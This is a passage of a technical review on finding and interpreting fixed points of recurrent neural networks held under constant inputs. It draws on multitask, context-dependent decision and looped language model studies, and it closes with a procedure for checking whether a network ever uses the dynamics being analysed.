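The network never receives mixed rule inputs in training. A rule input of 0.5 for each of two tasks doesn't correspond to any task, so training doesn't directly determine the fixed points there. Driscoll and colleagues did add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to each input, but this produces intermediate values only momentarily. They take the absence of bifurcations at unfamiliar inputs as evidence that the network reuses one mechanism for both tasks. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the network ever operates at the intermediate inputs.

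A jump in the relevant fixed point can also be either a bifurcation or a switch between fixed points that both persist. In the stimulus period, the state ends near a different stable point in MemoryPro than in MemoryAnti, so the closest fixed point has to switch somewhere along the interpolation, even though both stable points exist throughout. To tell such a switch from a bifurcation, the analyst needs all the nearby fixed points on both sides of the jump.

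The step size sets another limit, because fixed points can appear and vanish between two samples. In the decision network of Marraffa and colleagues, all four bifurcations fell within a span covering about 12% of the stimulus range. Steps of 5% of the range would place at most three samples in that span. An analyst can reduce the risk of missing fixed points by adding samples wherever an eigenvalue comes close to the stability threshold.

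Finally, a bifurcation on one path doesn't rule out a smooth path elsewhere. Take the self-exciting unit from earlier and add a second input, $g$, that weakens the self-excitation:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + (2-g)\tanh(h) + u$$

If one task has the input $u = -1$ and the other $u = 1$, both with $g = 0$, their fixed points are at −2.99 and 2.99, respectively. Linear interpolation from the first input to the second raises $u$ and keeps $g$ at 0. The lower fixed point vanishes when $u$ reaches 0.533, and the nearest remaining one is at about 2.5, so the test counts the two tasks' fixed points as distinct.

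On another path, $g$ rises to 1.5, then $u$ rises from −1 to 1, and then $g$ falls back to 0. The unit has exactly one fixed point throughout, which moves smoothly from −2.99 to 2.99. The same test therefore counts the fixed points at the two ends of this path as shared.

Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that checking every path is impractical, so they don't claim that two mechanisms are definitely separate. Concluding that two mechanisms are shared is also risky. With 20 inputs there are a great many indirect paths, and an analyst who tried enough of them might connect fixed points that have little to do with each other. A smooth result on the straight line is more persuasive because the analyst chooses that path in advance.

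### Learning a new input condition

A sustained rule input acts like a bias, so changing its weights changes the frozen-input system in every task period, even if the recurrent weights stay fixed. Driscoll and colleagues used this to test whether a network can perform a new task by reusing mechanisms it already has.

Networks first learned some of the tasks. All their weights were then frozen, and only the weights of a new rule input for MemoryAnti, one per unit, were trained. Networks that had learned all 14 other tasks picked up MemoryAnti quickly, and networks that had learned only DelayAnti and MemoryPro did about as well. DelayAnti requires reversing the stimulus and MemoryPro requires remembering it, so together they cover what MemoryAnti needs.

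Networks that had learned DelayPro and MemoryPro had no mechanism for the reversal, and they learned MemoryAnti more slowly and less reliably. In one network that did learn it, interpolating from DelayPro to MemoryAnti revealed a qualitative change in the stimulus period, so the new rule input had created a new relevant fixed point. The network still reused its old ring to hold the memory.

Adjusting a constant input does not work equally well for every task. ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample, which require the network to compare successive stimuli, share little with the other tasks. When Driscoll and colleagues held out either one and then trained only its rule input, the network performed worse than one that learned the task with all its weights trainable.

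### Is the ring made of fixed points?

Driscoll and colleagues found a ring at every step between the memory and response inputs. This is surprising because changing the held input almost certainly destroys a continuous attractor. The likely explanation is that most of the points on each ring are slow rather than fixed.

Marraffa and colleagues examined the ring in a 256-unit network from the multitask study, with the input from the MemoryPro memory period held on. They found only two fixed points on the ring, one stable and one unstable. Two slow paths run from the unstable point to the stable one, one around each side, forming the ring. Given unlimited time, nearly every memory on the ring would drift to the stable point. The network can do the task because the drift is slow compared with the delay, which lasts at most 1.6 seconds.

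A ring like this survives small changes in the equations because states approach it faster than they move along it. Fixed points can appear or vanish along the ring during an interpolation, as they can on the attracting curve in the decision network, while the ring and the memory that depends on it persist. Whether the analyst sees a ring or two isolated points depends on the cutoff for $q$.

The same issue may explain an apparent disagreement about the response period. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a network trained on the 15 tasks reproduces Driscoll and colleagues' finding of a ring that rotates into the output dimensions. By contrast, the 15-task network in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* has only one stable fixed point in the response period.

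That second study used continuation, which starts from a known fixed point, changes the held input slightly, and solves for the fixed point again nearby. The formula for $dh^*/dx$ can supply the first guess. Repeating this traces a branch of fixed points, including its unstable parts, and the eigenvalues along the branch show where the stability changes. The study started from several fixed points under the frozen input of the memory period and followed their branches as the fixation signal varied.

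A network with one stable fixed point in the response period can still respond in eight or eighty different directions if its state takes longer to reach that point than the response lasts, which is at most 700 milliseconds. A search that accepts slow points might then find a ring where continuation finds a single point. But the networks studied with the two methods may instead have learned different solutions. Applying both methods to the same network would distinguish these explanations.

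The study also looked for such transitions without searching for fixed points, by measuring how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's trajectories at each value of the fixation signal, for all 15 tasks. In MemoryPro, this sensitivity peaked in the same range of inputs where continuation found fixed points changing stability. The measure is useful for deciding where to look for bifurcations, but a peak doesn't prove there is one.

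### When the input itself is uncertain

The fixed-point finder in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* lets users specify a static input, so they can run the same search for each task period. The benchmark applies the finder both to networks trained on tasks and to models fitted to neural activity.

Models fitted to recordings from a brain area usually have to infer the area's input along with its dynamics, because the experimenter can't observe what the area receives from elsewhere. The benchmark describes a hypothetical model that reproduces the activity perfectly through its inferred inputs, with no help from its internal dynamics. A memory that the real circuit stores in two stable states could then appear in the model as an input that stays on. Holding this input constant would give a fixed point in the right place, but it would come from the input and not from the model's internal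 dynamics. The benchmark therefore scores the inferred inputs separately in its simulated datasets, where the true inputs are known.

### Language models that reread the prompt

Looped language models, a recent kind of language model, hold their input constant by design. They apply the same block of layers many times, whereas an ordinary transformer passes a text once through a stack of different layers. A looped model's hidden state therefore changes from one iteration to the next while the text stays the same.

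*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a re-read loop, used by the model Huginn, the state starts at random and the model receives the prompt again at every iteration. In a carry loop, used by Ouro, the model receives the prompt once, and afterwards only the looped state carries it.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines fixed points for Huginn as for a recurrent network under constant input. For a prompt $x$, a state $z^*$ is a fixed point if $F(z^*; x) = z^*$. Layers outside the loop turn the prompt into an embedding, which the model feeds into every iteration. The state includes the activity for every prompt token and the keys and values that the attention layers store. The state tends to approach a fixed point over the iterations, but some tokens settle earlier than others, and when a token settles is only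 weakly correlated with its position in the text (0.14).

The prompt is therefore the input condition, and each prompt has its own fixed points. If the model adds a token to the text, $x$ changes and so does the system. A neutral or average input could not replace the prompt in such an analysis.

*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains the reason for the design. Its model, which starts from a random state, also computes the embedding once and feeds it into every loop. Together, the random start and the repeated input push the model to learn a fixed point that depends on the prompt. Without the repeated input, the state can drift away from the prompt over many iterations.

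A one-unit example, with a number $e$ as the prompt, shows the difference. In the re-read loop $s_{r+1} = 0.5\,s_r + e$, the state approaches $2e$ from any starting point, so the result depends only on the prompt. In the carry loop $s_{r+1} = 0.5\,s_r$ with $s_0 = e$, the state approaches 0 for every prompt. A carry loop that runs for many steps needs several stable states, or a line of them, to keep different prompts apart. Its prompt sets the starting state, as a pulse does in the flip-flop task, so the fixed points to look for are those of the loop with no further input.

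## Should a context signal be held on while the stimulus is switched off?

Some tasks combine an input that stays on for the whole trial with others that keep changing. In context-dependent evidence accumulation, a network receives two streams of evidence at once, and a context signal determines which one it must add up. Analysts usually hold the context signal on, set both streams of evidence to zero, and search for slow points separately in each context.

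### Dots, clicks and context cues

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two monkeys to watch a cloud of moving coloured dots. The monkeys had to report which way most of the dots were moving in the motion context, and which colour was more common in the colour context. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated the context. The fixation point disappeared only when the monkey had to respond, so the context signal was on the whole time the dots were shown.

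Recordings showed that the irrelevant evidence still reached prefrontal cortex. To find out how the area might ignore it, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same task. In the network, they found an approximate line attractor, which stores the evidence so far, and a "selection vector", which determines which evidence moves the state along the line.

Later accounts show that the line attractor in this result belongs to the system with the context signal on and both streams of evidence off. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, describe a context input that switches the network between two approximately linear regimes. Marraffa and colleagues place the line attractor at zero stimulus.

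In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) adapted the task for rats. In each trial, a rat hears 1.3 seconds of randomly timed clicks at 40 per second. Each click comes from the left or the right and has a high or a low pitch. In the location context, the rat must turn towards the side with more clicks. In the frequency context, it must turn right if there were more high clicks and left if there were more low ones.

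The rats' context cue ends before the clicks begin, so the rats have to remember it. Pagan and colleagues' networks instead receive the context as a constant input. A network that received only a brief cue would have to store the context, so the analyst should search for fixed points with the context input at zero, as in the pulse tasks.

### How the context signal enters the equations

The derivation in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* shows what holding the context on achieves. The network follows

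$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + W\phi(h) + B_1u_1 + B_2u_2 + k_c$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two streams of evidence, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are their input weights, and $k_c$ is the constant push that the signal for context $c$ gives to each unit. The time constant $\tau$ sets the speed of the units, and $r = \phi(h)$ is the vector of their firing rates.

With the evidence at zero, a slow point satisfies $h_c^* \approx W\phi(h_c^*) + k_c$. A small change $\Delta h$ from this point changes the firing rates by $\Delta r \approx G_c\,\Delta h$. The gain matrix $G_c = \text{diag}(\phi'(h_c^*))$ contains the slope of each unit's activation function at the slow point. Subtracting the slow-point equation and multiplying by $G_c$ gives

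$$\tau\frac{d\Delta r}{dt} \approx -\Delta r + G_cW\,\Delta r + G_cB_1u_1 + G_cB_2u_2$$

The product $G_cW$ is the effective connectivity, and $G_cB_1$ and $G_cB_2$ are the effective inputs. (The low-rank study writes them as $GJ$ and $GI$.)

The context term $k_c$ has cancelled, so the context signal acts only through the point where the analyst evaluates the gains, as the command did in the sine-wave generator. With a tanh activation, a unit at $h = 0$ has a gain of 1. If the context signal moves the unit to $h = 2$, its gain falls to 0.07, and its response to the same evidence is about 14 times smaller.

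If the analyst searches with the context signals off, both contexts share one set of slow points, with one gain matrix at each. The effective connectivity and inputs are then the same for both contexts, so a click has the same effect in the linear system whether or not it is relevant. Adding the context back as a linear input, $G_0k_c$, doesn't change this, because the effects of inputs to a linear system add up. Leaving the context signal out of the search therefore removes the mechanism that the analysis was meant to explain.

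### What a click leaves behind

In each context, the matrix $-I + G_cW$ has one eigenvalue near 0, and its other eigenvalues have negative real parts. The slow mode's right eigenvector $\rho$ points along the line attractor. Its left eigenvector $s$, scaled so that $s\cdot\rho = 1$, is the selection vector.

A click pushes the state off the line in the direction of its effective input, $i = G_cB$. The parts of this push along the fast modes die away, and the state returns to the line a distance $s\cdot i$ from where it started. To solve the task, a network needs $s\cdot i$ to be larger in the context where the evidence is relevant than in the one where it isn't.

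The same product explains why the evidence should be off during the search. Relevant evidence has a large component along $s$, the slow mode's left eigenvector, so holding it on would remove the line of fixed points that the analyst wants to study. Irrelevant evidence would leave the line in place if it were perfectly filtered.

How often the network runs with zero evidence depends on the task. In Pagan and colleagues' networks, about two thirds of the 10-millisecond steps contain no click at 40 clicks per second, although the gaps are usually too short for the state to settle back onto the line. In the network of Mante and colleagues, the evidence is a noisy signal with a constant mean throughout the trial. Zero is the midpoint between evidence for the two choices, but the input doesn't stay there during a decision. The slow points at zero evidence show how small amounts of evidence add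 up, but not where strong, sustained evidence moves the state, which is why Marraffa and colleagues found different fixed points with the stimulus on.

### Changing the selection or changing the input

Let $s_1$ and $i_1$ be the selection vector and the effective input of one evidence stream in the context where it is relevant, and $s_2$ and $i_2$ the same quantities where it is irrelevant. Pagan and colleagues write the difference in its effect as

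$$s_1\cdot i_1 - s_2\cdot i_2 = \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i + \Delta s\cdot\bar{i}$$

where a bar means the average over the two contexts and $\Delta$ the difference between them. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

$$\tfrac12(s_1+s_2)\cdot(i_1-i_2) + \tfrac12(s_1-s_2)\cdot(i_1+i_2)$$

in which the mixed products $s_1\cdot i_2$ and $s_2\cdot i_1$ cancel, so the equation is exact. The first term is input modulation, the part that comes from a change in the effective input. The second is selection-vector modulation, which comes from a change in the recurrent dynamics.

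Pagan and colleagues then split the change in the input into a component along the line attractor, which gives direct input modulation, and a component at right angles to it, which gives indirect input modulation. They assume the line has the same direction in both contexts. In their recordings from rats, its directions in the two contexts differed by 1.6 degrees on average.

A system with two variables can produce all three effects. Let $p$ be the position on the line and $m$ an intermediate variable that feeds into it:

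$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,m + d\,u, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -m + e\,u$$

The selection vector is $(1, a)$ and the effective input is $(d, e)$, so a brief click of size 1 finally moves the state by $d + ae$ along the line. Three different changes of context switch this effect between 1 and 0:

| Mechanism | Evidence relevant | Evidence irrelevant | Movement along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | $a=1,\ d=0,\ e=1$ | $a=0,\ d=0,\ e=1$ | Gradual, $1-e^{-t}$ |
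| Indirect input modulation | $a=1,\ d=0,\ e=1$ | $a=1,\ d=0,\ e=0$ | Gradual, $1-e^{-t}$ |
| Direct input modulation | $a=1,\ d=1,\ e=0$ | $a=1,\ d=0,\ e=0$ | Immediate |

(In the last column, the $e$ in $e^{-t}$ is the usual constant, not the input weight.)

Irrelevant evidence can remain in the network under input modulation. A third variable could respond to every click without feeding into $p$, and the irrelevant evidence would still appear in recordings of the network's activity.

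The split depends on a convention when the selection vector and the input both change. Suppose $d$ is 0, and $a$ and $e$ are both 0.5 in the irrelevant context and 1 in the relevant one. The effect of a click then rises from 0.25 to 1. Starting from the irrelevant context, raising $a$ or $e$ alone adds 0.25, but raising both adds 0.75, so the remaining 0.25 cannot be attributed to either change alone. Using the averages $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{i}$ divides this remainder equally, so each mechanism gets 0.375.

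### The answer depends on the coordinates

The split also depends on whether the analyst describes the state by firing rates, $r$, or by the activations, $h$, that produce them. In terms of activations, the linearised equation is

$$\tau\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} \approx -\Delta h + WG_c\,\Delta h + B_1u_1 + B_2u_2$$

The evidence now enters through the fixed weights $B_1$ and $B_2$, so $\Delta i$ is zero and all of the context's effect counts as selection-vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues point out that Mante and colleagues, who linearised in these coordinates, therefore could not observe input modulation in their networks.

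The two versions describe the same dynamics. If $s$ is the selection vector for firing rates, then $G_cs$ is the one for activations, apart from its scale. The effect of a click is the same in both, because

$$(G_cs)\cdot B_1 = s\cdot(G_cB_1)$$

The gain is part of the selection vector on the left and part of the input on the right. Firing rates are practical because electrodes record them. Still, a claim that a network uses "selection-vector modulation" is incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates, just as a description of a fixed point is incomplete without its input condition.

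### Which mechanism do trained networks use?

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units on the click task, each starting from different random weights. They turned on one context signal at a time, set the evidence to zero and found the fixed points. They then linearised the dynamics in firing rates around the fixed point with the smallest output, where the network is closest to switching between its two answers. Linearising around other fixed points gave similar results.

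Most of the networks were close to pure selection-vector modulation. Mante and colleagues' conclusion about trained networks therefore held up in coordinates where it could have failed.

But the task doesn't require this mechanism. Starting from trained networks, Pagan and colleagues also engineered networks with any desired mixture of the three mechanisms, and these performed the task too. The recipe makes this possible because it sets the evidence to zero, so the evidence weights don't affect the fixed points, the gains or the selection vectors. The three components then depend linearly on the evidence weights, so one can choose new weights to give the desired mixture.

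The low-rank study offers a reason why trained networks might prefer one mechanism. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent patterns it can transmit. In a rank-one network, $W = mn^{\top}/N$, where $N$ is the number of units, so every unit receives the same weighted sum of the firing rates, multiplied by its own entry of $m$. The effective connectivity is

$$G_cW = \frac{(G_cm)\,n^{\top}}{N}$$

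Its left eigenvector is $n$ whatever the gains are. The context therefore can't change the direction of the selection vector, and the network has to rely on input modulation. The study trained 100 such networks of 512 units, which learned the task with unchanged selection vectors. (In activation coordinates, the selection vector of the same networks would be proportional to $G_cn$, and the result would be pure selection-vector modulation.)

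For the opposite case, the study used hand-built rank-three networks of 30,000 units each. Evidence first reaches an intermediate variable, which then feeds into the decision. The context signal changes the gain of the units that carry the second step, like the coefficient $a$ in the example above, without changing the effective inputs.

A network with higher-dimensional connectivity has more of these indirect routes, and the context can act on the recurrent dynamics through each of them. The study therefore predicted that such networks would rely more on selection-vector modulation. In 3,892 trained networks without a limit on rank, it measured the dimensionality of the connections as the sum of the squared singular values of $W$ divided by the largest squared singular value. The rank correlation between this measure and the share of selection-vector modulation was 0.919. The preference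 that Pagan and colleagues found may therefore come from training networks that start with random, high-dimensional connections, rather than from the demands of the task.

### What recordings can't settle

In a trained network, the analyst can hold the context signal on and compute $s$ and $i$ directly, but neither can be observed directly in an animal. Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats and found average trajectories much like those of the monkeys. But engineered networks with very different mechanisms produced similar trajectories, so the averages can't identify the mechanism.

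The timing of the response to a click is more informative. With direct input modulation, the response differs between contexts as soon as the click arrives, while with the other two mechanisms the difference grows gradually. Pagan and colleagues estimated this time course for location and pitch in each rat and found large differences between rats, and even between the two kinds of evidence in the same rat.

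If the position on the line determines the choice, how quickly the difference between contexts grows should also affect behaviour. When it grows gradually, a click just before the decision has little time to affect the choice differently in the two contexts, so the effect of context should be larger for early clicks. With direct input modulation, it should be the same for early and late clicks. To test this, Pagan and colleagues estimated the neural time courses from clicks in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural ones from clicks in the second half. The slopes of the two had a correlation of −0.73, with the predicted sign. This supports the idea that the rats differ in how quickly context takes effect, but it doesn't distinguish selection-vector modulation from indirect input modulation, since both are gradual.

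Soldado-Magraner and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity in the monkey recordings of Mante and colleagues. They fitted linear models of the form $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t$, where $z$ summarises the activity of the recorded neurons in a few dimensions, and inferred the evidence inputs $u_t$ from the data. In one class of models, the recurrent matrix $A$ could differ between contexts but the input weights $B$ could not, and in the other, only $B$ could differ.

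The two classes predicted held-out conditions about equally well. Letting both $A$ and $B$ change between contexts didn't improve the predictions, and letting only the starting state change made them substantially worse. The models explained about 27% of the variance in the recordings, which included neurons with weak or sparse responses. A more flexible model did hardly any better, so the assumption of linear dynamics doesn't seem to explain why the two classes performed similarly.

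In the models with changing inputs, modest changes were enough. The irrelevant motion input was on average 38% weaker than the relevant one, and the irrelevant colour input was 22% weaker. The directions of the motion and colour inputs also turned by about 33 and 25 degrees, respectively. These changes are easy to miss in plots of average activity, where the inputs look much the same in both contexts. The models with changing recurrence instead briefly sustained the relevant input while the irrelevant one decayed.

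Both classes of models also differed from a line attractor with a single slow mode. Between 35% and 55% of their modes decayed slowly relative to the 750-millisecond stimulus, compared with 20–22% in a trained network that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues analyzed the same way. *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* also questions whether a line attractor describes the monkeys. A network trained to reproduce both the monkeys' choices and the recorded responses had a grid of fixed points for different stimulus conditions instead of a line attractor. Part of this disagreement may come from the input condition. If the network is slightly leaky, each sustained stimulus has its own fixed point, which a search with the evidence set to zero would not show.

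More recordings of the same kind may not settle which mechanism the brain uses. The low-rank study found that, in trained networks, brief activity outside the dimensions of the evidence and the decision correlates strongly with selection-vector modulation (rank correlation 0.902). But it also constructed two networks with different mechanisms and identical activity. An experimenter would have to perturb the activity or know the connections to tell such networks apart.

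### A larger response isn't always a more useful one

The multitask networks of Driscoll and colleagues face a similar problem. In two of their 15 tasks, the network sees stimuli in two modalities and must ignore one of them. To see whether the rule input changes the network's sensitivity to a stimulus, Driscoll and colleagues linearised around the stable fixed point that the state approaches before the stimulus appears, with the rule and fixation inputs on. The stimulus then enters as a small change, and the size of the immediate response is

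$$\left\lVert J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h_{\text{context}},\,u_{\text{context}})}\;(u_{\text{stimulus}}-u_{\text{context}})\right\rVert$$

Some networks responded more strongly to each modality in the tasks that required it. The rule input moves the fixed point to where the units respond more strongly to the relevant stimulus. The context signal acts the same way through $G_c$ in the click task.

This measure gives the length of the effective input but leaves out the selection vector. In the two-variable example, suppose $a = 1$ and the effective input is $(0, 1)$ in the relevant context, while $a = 0$ and the effective input is $(0, 2)$ in the irrelevant one. The irrelevant evidence produces twice the immediate response but has no effect on the decision. Pagan and colleagues make the same objection to studies that infer early filtering from a weaker response to irrelevant evidence. Amplification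 at the context fixed point shows that the rule changes the input response, but one needs $s\cdot i$ to know whether the change affects the choice.

### A context signal that changes the whole regime

So far, the context signal has adjusted the gains around a line attractor that exists in both contexts. A constant input can also determine whether the network has fixed points to settle at. *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (Ogawa, Fumarola and Mazzucato, 2023) studies networks with random, untrained connections, where each unit receives a constant baseline input drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the brain, such a baseline might reflect arousal or movement.

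Changing only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ moves the network between several regimes. The network may settle at a fixed point or fluctuate chaotically forever. In some regimes, its starting state determines which of two fixed points it reaches, or whether it settles at a fixed point or remains chaotic.

The cause is again the gain, because chaos requires many units to receive inputs in the steep part of their activation function. In one example, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the activation function is steepest at 1. When $\sigma$ is 0.2, few units are in the steep part, and the network settles at a fixed point. When $\sigma$ is 0.4, enough units reach the steep part to make the network chaotic. When $\sigma$ is 0.9, the inputs are so spread out that many units fall on either side of the steep part, and the network settles again.

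Ogawa and colleagues used two of these regimes for two tasks. The network performed a delayed choice between two alternatives in the regime with two stable fixed points, and a delayed go/no-go task in the regime with a fixed point alongside chaos. Switching between the tasks required changing the baseline but not the recurrent connections. An analyst who set the baseline to zero, or to its average over the two tasks, could end up studying a regime that neither task uses.

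Even the correct baseline doesn't always determine what the network does, because past input can also matter, as it did for the self-exciting unit. When Ogawa and colleagues slowly raised and lowered $\sigma$, the network could be at a fixed point or chaotic at the same baseline, depending on which regime it had been in before.

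## How can one tell whether the network ever uses the dynamics being analysed?

A search can return a genuine fixed point that plays no part in the task, sometimes even when the analyst has held the right input constant. This can happen in four ways:

- The network never receives the held input.
- The network receives it, but not for long enough to get near the fixed point.
- The fixed point lies far from every state that the network passes through.
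- The state always starts in the basin of another fixed point. (The basin of a stable point is the set of states from which the network ends up there.)

### Chaos that disappears when the network reads

In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) trained a 228-unit LSTM to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, then set every input to zero, a condition that never occurs in that task. They ran the network from two starting states that differed by at most $10^{-7}$ in each component. The two trajectories agreed for a while and then diverged strongly, and neither settled into a repeating pattern, so the zero-input system is chaotic.

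When Laurent and von Brecht gave the same network real text, however, its trajectories converged after about 70 steps, even though they started from two states that were far apart and received the same words each time. They show this for a single unit, so differences in other units may have lasted longer. Still, an analyst who studied only the zero-input system would have described a sensitivity to the starting state that disappears when the network receives text.

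Laurent and von Brecht justify using zero input on the grounds that it approximates a step where the current word hardly affects the state. Text may well contain such words, but chaos only shows after many of them in a row. In a two-unit LSTM with random weights, a difference of $10^{-7}$ between two states took about 50 steps without input to become large, growing by roughly 40% per step.

They also designed a gated network that can't be chaotic without input:

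$$h_t = \theta_t \odot \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \odot \tanh(Wx_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means unit-by-unit multiplication. The gates $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the previous state and the current word. At zero input the second term vanishes and the first shrinks every unit's value, so all states decay to $h = 0$, the only fixed point.

This network predicts text almost as well as an LSTM with the same number of parameters. On the Penn Treebank, its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word, where lower is better) was 106.3, against 105.1 for the LSTM. Laurent and von Brecht conclude that the capacity for chaos can't explain the LSTM's success at this task. Their own network's single fixed point can't explain its success either, since that point is the same whatever the network has learned.

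Even the rate of decay towards that point can mislead. Linearising at $h = 0$ gives a diagonal recurrent Jacobian with entries $\sigma(b_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $b_i$ is the bias of unit $i$'s gate. With a bias of 4.6, the unit keeps 99% of its value per step. But during reading the gate also depends on the word, and a word that lowers the gate's input by 4.6 makes the unit lose half its value in one step. Laurent and von Brecht measured forgetting after the text had stopped, by giving a two-layer version 1,000 words followed by zeros. The slowest units kept information for about 10 to 20 steps in the first layer and about 100 in the second.

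Zero input can be a reasonable choice for text. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started their sentiment network from states it had visited and ran it without input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. But an input condition that suits one network can mislead in another, so the analyst has to test it on each network.

### Too little time to arrive

An input can also occur in the task but end before the network gets close to the fixed point. Along a mode with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the state covers a fraction $1 - \lambda^T$ of the distance to the fixed point in $T$ steps under the frozen input. In 20 steps this is 88% for an eigenvalue of 0.9 but only 18% for 0.99, which is why the leaky integrator stayed so far from its fixed point at 10.

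The fixed point at 10 nevertheless predicts every step of the leaky integrator exactly, because the network is linear:

$$h_t - 10 = 0.99\,(h_{t-1} - 10)$$

Whether the network ends up at 10 depends on how long the input lasts, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it does. A claim about how the state moves can be correct even if the state never gets there.

### The right fixed points in the wrong period

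In the single-task network of Driscoll and colleagues, the context and memory periods of MemoryPro have the same input, so the ring that stores the direction in the memory period already exists in the context period. The network doesn't use the ring during the context period because its state settles at the central point, which it doesn't use in the memory period.

Networks trained on many tasks have far more unused fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues explain that these points don't interfere with the current task because the state is closer to the fixed points needed for that task. Consistent with this, when tasks required similar processing of the stimulus, the network began the stimulus period in nearby states and its trajectories initially moved in similar directions.

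Damage to a network can also add a fixed point without ruining its performance. Sussillo and Barak added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights of the network that averages the last two pulses. The plane of slow points stayed in about the same place, though the dynamics there became faster, and a new fixed point appeared away from the plane. The network still performed the task with a mean squared error below 0.01.

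Whether a fixed point counts as unused depends on the trials. The self-exciting unit from earlier never reaches its upper stable point if it starts at the lower one and receives only weak pulses. If the task also includes pulses strong and long enough to flip it, the unit uses both points as memories. Noise can also carry a state into another basin, so an analyst who switches noise off should check that noisy trials end in the same basins as noise-free ones.

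### Fixed points that matter without a visit

Some fixed points that the state never reaches are still worth keeping because they predict how it moves elsewhere. The saddles in the 3-bit flip-flop determine which memory a pulse leads to, although normal trajectories pass them at a distance. The fixed point in the middle of each sine wave predicts the wave's frequency, although the oscillation never goes there.

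Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, studied an extreme case: networks with random, untrained connections in which each unit receives a constant input. When the connections are strong enough, the activity is chaotic and the number of fixed points grows exponentially with the number of units. In a large network, all of them are unstable.

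Stubenrauch and colleagues calculated that the fixed points of a large network all lie at nearly the same distance from the origin, in a thin spherical shell. The trajectories occupy another thin shell, further out. The two shells stop overlapping as the network grows, so no trajectory reaches a fixed point.

Stubenrauch and colleagues tested whether such fixed points are relevant to the network's dynamics. At each moment, they linearised the dynamics around the fixed point nearest to the current state and used this to predict the velocity. In networks of 100 units, the correlation between the predicted and actual velocity was about 0.5 on average, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of the variance.

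They also found that predictions stayed good when they linearised around a copy of the current state that they had only lengthened or shortened, but quickly got worse when they rotated the copy away from the state's direction. A fixed point can therefore be far from the state and still informative if it lies in nearly the same direction from the origin. This result comes from random networks, and a trained network may behave differently.

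The lengthened and shortened copies also show that a state needn't be a fixed point to give good predictions. $F$ is smooth, so linearising around any sufficiently close state predicts the next step well, provided the expansion includes the drift at that state. To show that a state's being a fixed point matters, the analyst needs further evidence, such as a decay rate, a frequency or a boundary between outcomes that follows from the point's eigenvalues and appears in the network's behaviour. The pulse experiment in the flip-flop and the frequencies of the sine-wave generator provide such evidence.

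### A procedure for checking

The following checks cover all four ways of going wrong without discarding useful fixed points too early:

1. Compare the held input with the inputs in the task, and note how long it lasts when it occurs.
2. Record hidden states while the network performs the task, and start the searches from them.
3. Measure the distance from each recorded state to the nearest fixed point.
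4. Start from the recorded states at the beginning of a task period, hold the input constant, and run the network forward for as long as that input really lasts.
5. Linearise around the fixed points, predict each next state from the present one, and compare the predictions with the network.
6. Pick the fixed point that is relevant to the claim, using the results of the last two checks.
7. When plotting the flow, mask the regions that the network doesn't visit.

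If the held input never occurs, the fourth check can show only what the frozen-input system does. The fifth check is then the main test, because it compares the analysis with steps the network takes under real inputs.

### Where to start and how to measure distance

Studies differ in how they choose the starting states. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used 10,000 hidden states from test reviews. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* used only six for each rhythm, consisting of the average activity during the rhythm and five slightly perturbed copies. The average of an oscillation usually lies inside the loop rather than on it, so it is a sensible place to look for a fixed point at the centre. But you can't tell whether other fixed points exist by searching from six nearly identical states.

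Even a wide search can miss fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) studies networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, where solving a limited number of linear equations finds every fixed point. One such network had 17 fixed points, and an approximate search method using the same number of matrix inversions generally failed to find them all. Minimising $q$ is a different method, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list either. A large distance to the nearest known fixed point may therefore mean that the search missed a closer one.

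A search that starts from a task state can also end far from it. Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs*, used 10,000 starting points and Newton's method, which can take very large steps. They accepted solutions with a speed below 0.01, but a low speed doesn't show that a point is near the task states. By default, rnntoolkit discards points whose normalised distance from the starting states exceeds 10. This filter selects for points near the task states only if the starting states come from the task. The search function also returns an unfiltered list, so the analyst can inspect what the filter removed.

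A fixed cutoff on the Euclidean distance wouldn't work for networks of different sizes. If every unit is off by 0.1, the distance is 1 in a network of 100 units and 2 in a network of 400. The gap between the two shells in the random networks of Stubenrauch and colleagues also grows with the square root of the number of units, so any such cutoff would remove every fixed point in a large enough network. It is more informative to compare the distance with the typical distance between two task states, or with how far the state moves during a trial.

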